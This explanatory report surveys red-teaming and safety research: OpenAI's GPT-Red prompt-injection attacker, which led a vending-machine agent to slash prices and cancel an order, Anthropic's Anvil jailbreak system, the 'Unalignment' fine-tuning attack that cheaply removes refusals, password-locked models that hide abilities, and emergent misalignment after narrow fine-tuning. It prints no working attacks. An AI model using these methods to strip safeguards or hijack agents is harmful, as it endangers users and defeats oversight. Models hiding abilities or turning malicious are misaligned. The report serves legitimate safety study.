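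A smaller experiment supports this. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and let them carry lessons from one task to the next. The models progressed at similar speeds on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

The team also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The result is impressive, but few outside attackers would have an accurate simulation of their target.

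Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would not consider. The competition could not have tested this, since each scenario came with a goal and a place to put the attack, and the attacker only had to decide what to write.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its models harder to attack. Earlier versions had supplied training material for each production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red did so for GPT-5.6.

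A model can learn to resist the attacks in its training data and remain vulnerable to others. To check for this, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each domain (web search, for example) and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the test. These tests are unusually hard, and grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

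The ASR was much lower in the other main test, in which GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios, with practice attempts allowed. It fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. That figure is an average over attempts, so it doesn't measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. But the test ran without the system-level safeguards that surround a deployed model, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

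The order of training probably has the opposite effect and lowers the 4% figure. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still adapt during the exercise by querying GPT-5.6, but it had not been trained against that model. An attacker that had been would be a harder test and would presumably score above 4%.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. One attack was initially graded as a success, but a person checked it and found a grading error. The attacks' writers had no chance to adjust them for GPT-5.6, so this test only measured its resistance to existing attacks.

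All these figures concern prompt injection, mostly in text. GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues plan to do more on all three. Its failure to inject instructions into GPT-5.6 is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists a user who wants forbidden help.

### Anvil

Anthropic had been relying on contractors and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. As its safeguards got stronger, these testers found less. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's work, describes a bounty on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The report also says that two outside teams spent more than 225 hours looking for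 a universal jailbreak in a cybersecurity test of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and found none.

In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build a method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had succeeded, and in November it published details of the system under the name Anvil.

Anvil runs many sessions of Claude in parallel. Each session attacks a protected model, studies the replies and adjusts its next attempt, and researchers can suggest ideas to start from. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general abilities, unlike GPT-Red, which was trained specifically to attack, so a stronger version of Claude usually makes Anvil stronger. The tools around the model also matter. Anthropic's previous system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks against protected models, and Anvil completed 118 on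 a similar budget.

Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers in three areas. 智东西 reported all three results below, and Anthropic's October announcement includes the first.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons (8 questions, each with 3 generations of classifier) | Weeks to months of bounty time | More severe finding than the best human one in 23 of 24 pairs, equal in the other, within 24 to 48 hours |
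| Complete cyberattacks in a simulation (24 pairs of task and model) | Reported success in 11 of the 22 pairs they tried | Success in all 24, with the first taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Leaks of the reasoning that a model normally keeps hidden from users | First substantive leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantive leak after 435 requests |

A test result is useful to a developer only if it relates to real attacks, and there is some evidence that Anvil's results do. Anthropic used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifier that prevents leaks of reasoning. Between an early version and the current one, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantive leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. Over the same period, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning through Anthropic's public interface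 fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1, and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time and doesn't attribute the whole decline to Anvil.

### What the comparisons with people hold constant

In the biological weapons test, Anvil and the bounty participants had the same questions and faced the same classifiers, but Anvil had more access. It can probe the classifiers' scores with tools that Anthropic's previous system lacked and that a member of the public would not normally have. It also depends on a version of Claude with its safeguards turned off. When Anthropic turned them on, they blocked as many as 97% of the attack sessions, usually at the first request. To copy Anvil, an outsider would first need a comparable model whose safeguards didn't block the work.

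People also do better with more access. Anthropic has let American and British government testers try safeguards before launch and work with model versions that had different levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, this helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses. None of these comparisons gave skilled people the same tools as Anvil, so they don't show how much of its lead would remain if people had those tools.

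Whether this is unfair depends on what the developer wants to find out. A developer with two days to find weaknesses before a release should use every advantage it has, and Anvil is clearly better than a bounty for that purpose. But a bounty provides information that Anvil can't about what outsiders are likely to find after the release.

The times are also hard to compare directly. The testers' 430 hours over seven weeks come to about 61 hours a week, or one and a half people working full time, while Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are clock time with many sessions running at once. Comparing budgets properly would mean comparing the testers' pay with the cost of the computing. The number of requests is a fairer measure than time, and on that measure Anvil's jailbreaks in the biological weapons test were still more severe on average.

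The figure of 435 requests against 102,200 is the most striking and probably the least reliable, because it compares one event on each side, and either side could have been lucky. A more reliable comparison is that after 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, while the experts had only just found their first leak. The experts took more than 27 hours to find that leak, so if they made all 102,200 requests in about that time, they averaged roughly one a second. They must have been running programs of their own rather than typing, so this comparison is between two kinds of automation. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and in the number of tasks it could cover.

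The cybersecurity result depends on what counts as a success. Under Anthropic's strict rule, the protected model had to carry out every step of the attack. Anthropic checked the experts' 11 successes and found that a less protected model had helped to write or run the code in nine of them. By the strict rule, the experts succeeded in 2 of 22 pairs, compared with 24 of 24 for Anvil. The rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work. But a criminal has no reason to follow it and could get the hard parts from a protected model and the rest from an unprotected one, so the experts' original 11 of 22 is more relevant for estimating what an attacker could achieve.

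Anthropic also decided how severe each finding was. *Previous goals* (2026) records the goal Anthropic set in February, which was for its own report to assess whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Anthropic then judged that they were. With 23 wins out of 24, a somewhat different scale would probably not have changed the verdict, but the company chose the test, ran it and scored the results itself.

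Severity scores also don't measure variety, and the human testers' attacks were more varied. Anthropic sampled attacks from both sides and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. People had used 48 of these and Anvil 36, with 30 in common. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the 18 that only people had used were fairly weak, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for the six that only Anvil had used. Anvil may also have used some of those 18 in attacks that weren't sampled. Still, a developer who replaced its bounty with Anvil would have found more serious problems, much sooner, but could have missed as many as 18 of the 48 strategies that people tried.

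## How does fine-tuning expose what a refusal conceals?

GPT-Red and Anvil use large amounts of computing to find inputs that get past a model's refusals. In 2023, Bhardwaj and Poria, of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, instead spent less than $2 training ChatGPT to stop refusing, then asked it harmful questions in plain language. Their method, Unalignment, works as an attack, but they also proposed it as a way to measure what a model's refusals conceal. They argued that if a little training brings out harmful answers, the model must already have been capable of giving them.

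### Three versions of one model

The method involves three versions of the same model:

$$\mathcal{M} \xrightarrow{\;S\;} \mathcal{M}_s \xrightarrow{\;S_u\;} \mathcal{M}_u$$

Before safety training, the model $\mathcal{M}$ helps with any request, whatever the user intends. Safety training, $S$, turns $\mathcal{M}$ into $\mathcal{M}_s$, which refuses harmful requests. Unalignment, $S_u$, then turns $\mathcal{M}_s$ into $\mathcal{M}_u$, which answers harmful requests.

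Bhardwaj and Poria want to remove the refusals from $\mathcal{M}_s$ and leave everything else in it alone. They don't claim to have recovered $\mathcal{M}$, although $\mathcal{M}_u$ answers harmful questions as $\mathcal{M}$ did. Safety training may have changed the model irreversibly, and reversing it would itself alter the model under test. A harm that shows up in $\mathcal{M}_u$ may therefore come from pretraining, later instruction data or the safety training itself, and a tester can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

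Besides invariance, Bhardwaj and Poria want a safety test to be universal, meaning that it should work on any model. Otherwise, comparisons between models are hard to interpret. Suppose a jailbreak works on one chatbot 80% of the time and on another 5%. The second may have better safety training, or the jailbreak may happen to suit the first.

In Bhardwaj and Poria's view, prompt-based attacks fail on universality. Fine-tuning works on a wide range of models, but its invariance is in doubt.

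### Making the examples

Unalignment is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a harmful question with a detailed, helpful answer, and the model learns to predict the answer token by token.

The questions came from Bhardwaj and Poria's earlier work. *IterAlign* (2024), which used the same collection, describes 1,960 questions on 10 topics, each with about 10 subtopics. The answers were harder to get, since a model with strong safeguards would refuse to write them. Bhardwaj and Poria used a small version of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot whose refusals were easy to get around. When prompted to reason step by step, Vicuna gave harmful answers to about half the questions. They fine-tuned it on only the harmful answers and asked again. After several rounds they had a detailed harmful answer to every question, which gave them the material to unalign the other models.

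The source of the answers matters to the argument. They came from a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that had learned to chat by imitating ChatGPT, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have learned much chemistry or hacking from them, though it could still have learned a style of answering.

Bhardwaj and Poria fine-tuned six open-weight models, four versions of Vicuna and two of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They kept the training brief so that the models would learn as little as possible from the examples. They fine-tuned ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo) on only the first 100 examples, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which had opened that August. OpenAI said in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that it would screen customers' training data with automated moderation, including a system based on GPT-4. The 100 examples evidently passed this screening. At the prices in that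 announcement, $2 paid for training on 250,000 tokens, so a bill of under $2 is plausible.

### The results on harmful questions

Of the 700 test questions, 500 came from the study that introduced gradient-guided suffixes. The other 200, known as DangerousQA, came from researchers who had asked an older OpenAI model for questions that fitted six adjectives, including "racist", "illegal" and "toxic". None of the 700 appeared in the training examples, and fewer than 2% were close enough to a training question to count as rewordings. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the researchers assessed any that it refused to judge.

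Fine-tuning raised ChatGPT's pooled attack success rate from 2.7% to about 88%. Bhardwaj and Poria write that the rate before fine-tuning was "less than 1%", but the counts in their table give 2.7%. They may have meant the 500-question set alone, where the rate was 0.8%. They also report no harmful answers from unmodified ChatGPT on DangerousQA in a separate comparison of prompts, but 15 in their main results. The starting rate is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion holds because 88% is far above any of these starting rates.

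Fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers across the six open-weight models from 4.5% to about 91%. The Llama models changed most. The smaller one gave 3 harmful answers out of 700 before fine-tuning and 655 afterwards, and the larger one went from 2 to 652. They had been the most cautious of the seven models, and after fine-tuning they had the two highest rates.

The Llama results are better evidence about safety training than the Vicuna results. Vicuna had learned to refuse mainly by copying ChatGPT's conversations, and Bhardwaj and Poria attribute some of its results to its lack of safety alignment. Their evidence that safety training is shallow therefore comes mostly from ChatGPT and the two Llamas.

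The test questions were new to the models but similar to the training questions. Both sets consist of short, blunt requests that nearly any developer would want a model to refuse. The results therefore show that the change spreads from some requests of this kind to others. They are weaker evidence about harm that emerges slowly in a long conversation, or that depends on what an agent does with its tools.

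### What prompts achieved on the same questions

Bhardwaj and Poria also tried three prompt-based attacks on DangerousQA. One asked the model to reason before answering (chain of thought). Another set up a role-play (chain of utterances), and they wrote a third specifically for Anthropic's Claude models. The last column below shows the ASR on the same 200 questions after fine-tuning.

| Model | Plain question | Chain of thought | Role-play | Claude prompt | Unalignment |
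|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3, 7B | 2.5% | 52.2% | 87.5% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13B | 2.7% | 49.0% | 83.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 10.0% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 88.5% | 85.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 2.5% | 46.0% | 93.0% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 1.0% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 0% | 0.5% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 84.5% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0.5% | 72.8% | 2.4% | 83.0% |
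| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 65.1% | 0.6% | – |
| Claude 1.3 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 17.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Claude 2 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 59.0% | – |

The prompts' success varied widely by model. The Claude prompt worked on most questions against Claude and Vicuna but almost never against ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Llama. The role-play prompt showed nearly the opposite pattern on the commercial models. Unalignment had a success rate between 83% and 90.5% on every model it was applied to. Bhardwaj and Poria call this consistency universality.

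On each of the four Vicuna models, however, the best prompt beat fine-tuning by about three percentage points. A tester who could pick the right prompt for each model would have needed fine-tuning mainly for the two Llama models.

Bhardwaj and Poria's comparison also makes fine-tuning's advantage on ChatGPT look larger than it is. They contrast the 70% that prompts had reached after nearly a year of work with the nearly 90% that fine-tuning reached within days, but those figures come from different sets of questions. On DangerousQA alone, prompts reached 73% and fine-tuning reached 83%. The time and effort that fine-tuning saves are probably a better argument for it here.

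OpenAI announced that fine-tuning for GPT-4 would be available later that year, but Bhardwaj and Poria report no fine-tuning results for GPT-4 or either Claude model. They could still test all three with prompts, which makes prompting the more widely applicable test.

### Checking that nothing else changed

To show that Unalignment meets the invariance requirement, Bhardwaj and Poria ran the six open-weight models through three standard benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. These are the average scores:

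| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common human falsehoods | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and problem-solving in many subjects | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about what happens next | 79.5 | 77.4 |

The paper gives the second MMLU average as 50.71, a slight rise, but the six individual scores average 50.08, a slight fall. The changes are small either way. Scores for individual models changed more, and the larger Llama lost almost five points on HellaSwag.

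Three of the Vicuna models became less capable when trained on the harmful examples alone, so Bhardwaj and Poria mixed in ordinary conversations that contained no terms related to safety or ethics. The results for those three therefore show that a careful tester can preserve a model's abilities during Unalignment, not that Unalignment preserves them by itself. Bhardwaj and Poria did not test the utility of ChatGPT, the source of the paper's best-known number.

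Utility checks are good at catching general damage to a model, which can make test results misleading. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell by no more than a tenth. When they removed the limit, some models looked very harmful by the usual measure but had lost so much ability that they might have been of little use to a criminal. Defenses can also damage a model. One erasure method that Che and colleagues tested kept scores on hazardous biology down to 36% under the best attack, far lower than its rivals did, but left the model less able to write fluently.

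These benchmarks can't detect a narrow change. If fine-tuning taught a model to express contempt for a particular religion, the model could still answer every question about physics or everyday events exactly as before, and its three scores would stay the same despite the new harm. Stable scores are therefore necessary for invariance but far from sufficient.

Bhardwaj and Poria also checked whether fine-tuning was making the models invent things. They scored the harmful answers to DangerousQA for helpfulness from 1 to 10, reasoning that invented answers would score badly. Answers after Unalignment averaged 9.62, and answers drawn out by the role-play prompt averaged 8.90. These scores rule out gibberish and vague half-answers, but confident, well-organised false instructions could also score highly unless somebody checks the facts. The training examples were also chosen for being detailed,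 so the models may have learned to write answers that look helpful.

When Bhardwaj and Poria fine-tuned ChatGPT on larger sets, 1,000 examples worked better than 100, but about 2,000 worked no better than 1,000. They suggest that at that size, Unalignment may stop being a good probe and change the model's internal properties more than it uncovers hidden harms. Another possible explanation is that a success rate near 90% has little room to rise. If their suspicion is right, it also applies to their results for the open-weight models, which they trained on 1,960 examples.

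### Newer models

All the models in the 2023 experiments have long been superseded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the ChatGPT version used in them shut down in September 2024, and it set an October 2026 shutdown date for the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo models and their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI also stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. After that, outsiders won't be able to repeat this kind of test on OpenAI's closed models through the self-serve platform, although OpenAI can still run it internally.

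Later models still have this weakness. In TamperBench, every model was vulnerable to at least one form of tampering that left most of its general ability intact. Hossain and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The most effective attack on each model raised its score above 0.74, even for the five models with extra defences against tampering. This is a weaker kind of universality than Bhardwaj and Poria had in mind, because Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and what worked varied between models.

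The Microsoft study *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a very small training signal could shift the safety behaviour of 15 open-weight models across many categories of harm.

Fine-tuning can also be informative about models that only their developer will ever fine-tune. Che and colleagues used five prompt-based attacks as stand-ins for attacks not yet invented, and compared them with tampering, such as fine-tuning, on models trained to forget hazardous biology. Prompts tended to recover more of the knowledge from models where fine-tuning also recovered more, and fine-tuning usually recovered the most. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to make a pessimistic estimate of what future prompts might achieve. That estimate depends on a correlation measured only on versions of a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

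### From a cheap attack to a hidden harm

Bhardwaj and Poria's argument goes from the ease of the attack to a conclusion about what the model contained beforehand. It has three premises:

1. Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, including knowledge that is useful for causing harm.
2. A guardrail that a small amount of training can remove was shallow.
3. That small amount of training adds no harms of its own.

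If all three are true, the harms that appear after fine-tuning were in the model before it, and the refusals were concealing them.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Developers have good reason not to remove all knowledge of chemistry from a model, and Che and colleagues found that even training designed to erase knowledge often left it recoverable.

Bhardwaj and Poria define a guardrail as deep when it is hard to find a systematic way around it, and they give a reasonable explanation of why many guardrails aren't. Examples of good answers cover a tiny part of what a model could say, so a model trained on them may learn the style of a refusal without learning which requests are harmful. Reinforcement learning trains the model toward a score that only approximates what people want, which leaves other gaps.

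Depth is presumably a matter of degree, however, and ASR after fine-tuning measures it poorly. Bhardwaj and Poria suggest using Unalignment to compare safety-training methods, but their seven models all ended up between 85% and 94%, too close together to tell much about the methods. It would be more informative to measure how much training it takes to break a guardrail. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning (16 rounds of adjusting the weights) could undo the best erasure methods they tested. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or more, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

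The second premise also depends on the third. By Bhardwaj and Poria's definition, no feasible method should make a well-aligned model act maliciously "without altering its intrinsic behavior". If fine-tuning alters that behaviour, its success doesn't show that the original guardrail was shallow.

So the argument rests mainly on the third premise, which has much better evidence for knowledge than for willingness. A hundred answers written by a weaker model can't have taught ChatGPT the answers to hundreds of different questions, so if its new answers are correct, it almost certainly had the information already. But the examples were designed to make it willing to share that information, so the fine-tuning may have created that willingness.

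When a fine-tuned model explains how to make a weapon, it is fair to say that the refusal was hiding something, because the knowledge is the dangerous part. Bhardwaj and Poria also used Unalignment to look for social bias, with a set of 101 questions called XEQUITEST. Those results are harder to interpret, because the harm in prejudice consists largely of being willing to state a preference between groups of people. A model that has just learned to answer whatever it is asked may state a preference because the bias was already there or because it has learned to always give an answer. The benchmark scores would look the same either way. To tell the two apart, a tester would need a model whose prejudices are known before the fine-tuning starts.

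## Does fine-tuning reveal a harm or create one?

The claim that a fine-tuned model's harmful behavior was already present in the original model can mean three different things. The original may have had the *knowledge*, meaning its weights already held the information in the harmful answer. It may have had the *tendency*, meaning it would have behaved this way fairly often without its guardrails. Or it may show the harm in *use*, meaning people could elicit it from the deployed system without changing the weights.

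A model's abilities, its tendencies and the output its users see can easily differ. A model trained on a lot of crime fiction can describe a poisoning convincingly without ever recommending one, and a model with a strong prejudice may be deployed with a classifier that blocks every expression of it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction for abilities. It defines a model as *exhibiting* an ability if it does well on a representative set of inputs, and as *possessing* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. By this definition, a model doesn't possess an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, although that ability can still matter if the model is open-weight.

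### What safety training leaves in place

The case for revelation starts with how little safety training seems to change. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Safety training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but if it did start one, it would be as likely to finish it as before.

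Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for this pattern by comparing Llama 2 Chat and Google's Gemma with their base models, the pretrained networks before any fine-tuning. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the team started its replies with a stock apology and refusal and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. The same change lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had any safety training, but pretraining text presumably contains many refusals, and people who have just refused seldom go on to help.

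Safety training could therefore get most of its visible effect by changing a few opening words, and the safety-trained Llama did open 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues then compared its predictions with the base model's at each point in a harmful answer, and found a large difference for the first few tokens and a much smaller one after that. When they started the safety-trained model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful response 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. This attack doesn't change the weights, so it can't have taught the model anything lasting, though 40 tokens of an answer do give it some help.

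Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also had its largest effect on the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, and to 87.9% after six. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. This fits the shallow account, although a reply that has to open with a refusal will usually stay harmless even if fine-tuning has changed the rest of the model.

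Llama 2 and the first Gemma models are old, and safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can internally detect that an answer is harmful even when they are well into writing it. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model's outputs may therefore make its safety training look shallower than it is.

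Two studies looked inside models to see what happens to an unwanted ability after fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the first skill. The researchers use the term "wrapper" for the thin layer that fine-tuning had added. More aggressive fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation as well.

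Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found sets of weights in a medium-sized version of GPT-2 that pushed it towards toxic words. They then trained the model to prefer non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic weights barely changed. Many tiny adjustments elsewhere had steered the model's internal activity away from the states that triggered those weights. When the team made just seven of the toxic sets easier to trigger, the score rose back to 0.458, and the model was as fluent as before.

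This is a much cleaner demonstration of hidden harm than Unalignment. Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity without training the model on any toxic text, so the model could not have learned it from the test. They also knew how toxic the model had been originally. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the harm was mostly abusive language. The mechanism also differed from that in the counting networks, where the added layer was concentrated in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model, which is common in preference training, spreads the change more thinly.

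### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

With most models, nobody knows exactly what safety training has hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned a model to do its best on a task when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On programming problems, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a Pythia model with 1 billion. The team then tried to recover the ability through further fine-tuning without the password. They could measure how much came back because they knew how well the model performed with the password.

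On tasks that need long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a worked solution. Demonstrations from one subject could also recover hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

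When the demonstrations came from a weaker Llama model, the unlocked model did better than that Llama but often fell well short of its own real ability. Bhardwaj and Poria's examples also came from a weaker model, so Unalignment may understate the knowledge ChatGPT had. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, even the best demonstrations left the unlocked model far short of its real ability. A model that still fails at a task after fine-tuning may therefore have the ability anyway.

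These experiments measure how reliably fine-tuning recovers an ability the model already has. A tester also needs to know how quickly a model that lacks the ability could learn it, because fast learning would look like recovery.

Jain and colleagues ran that comparison with small models that write simple stories. Some had learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and the team fine-tuned them to stop. It then trained them to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining stories had contained no twists. Two of the six retrained models happened to start at the same level as the control, which makes them the easiest to compare:

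| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the ability, first model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Had the ability, second model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never had the ability | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By the end of fine-tuning, the control wrote as many twists as the other models, so only the speed of learning can indicate which models once had the ability. The published percentages are rather weak evidence of a difference in speed. Nearly all of them are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the gap between 44% and 31% would then be two stories. The models' prediction errors are better evidence, because they fell quickly in the models that had once written twists, and the control never caught up.

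A slow recovery doesn't prove that the ability was absent, either. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock an ability in models trained from the start to hide it as in models trained to hide it later.

All of these tests concern abilities. A model can learn a tendency from a few examples much more easily than it can learn an ability, so a tester needs stronger evidence before saying that the model had the tendency before fine-tuning.

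### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, answered with code that had security flaws.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and added controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated sets of correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They then gave the models 44 prompts, mostly unrelated to the training. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted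 something illegal or unethical.

In every field tested, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. The amount and format of the training were the same, so the content of the answers must have made the difference. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones.

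Wang and colleagues tested whether safety training had been hiding this behaviour by repeating the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. If safety training had been hiding it, this version should have behaved badly from the start. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7%, because of problems in a few narrow areas, and showed no general misalignment. After training on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. Fine-tuning had therefore created most of this behaviour rather than revealed it.

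The misalignment seems to draw on something the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment without any fine-tuning, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

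Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Most plausibly, these models learned from pretraining how malicious characters talk, and fine-tuning created most of their tendency to talk that way by default. The distinction between existing knowledge and a new tendency isn't perfectly sharp, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict from a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning which prompts it would handle badly afterward.

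Wang and colleagues also took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, the misalignment had disappeared. This suggests that a little training can switch a model between several kinds of behaviour that it learned in pretraining, rather than reveal a hidden nature. If a few harmful examples could reveal what a model is really like, these 200 harmless ones would have revealed that the same model was really well behaved.

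Rates of emergent misalignment vary widely between studies. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites much weaker results. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. Dickson found rates well under 1%, and even the control fine-tuning raised them above the unmodified model's.

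The overall rate can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large rise in one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. Replies also became less coherent in every model tested, so some that seem malicious may only be incoherent.

A tester can't rule out this kind of side effect just by reading the training examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that data can look harmless to a monitor and still make a model misaligned.

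### What harmless fine-tuning does

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the same version of ChatGPT that Bhardwaj and Poria used. Their training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also tried sets of 10 to 100 openly harmful examples, and measured how often GPT-4 gave the replies its highest harmfulness rating:

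| Training data | ChatGPT before | ChatGPT after | Llama 2 Chat 7B before | Llama 2 Chat 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |

The "before" figures differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset. The team suggests that a model may lose some of its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be more helpful may weaken its training to be harmless. Safeguards weakened more for some kinds of harm, including malware and fraud, than for others.

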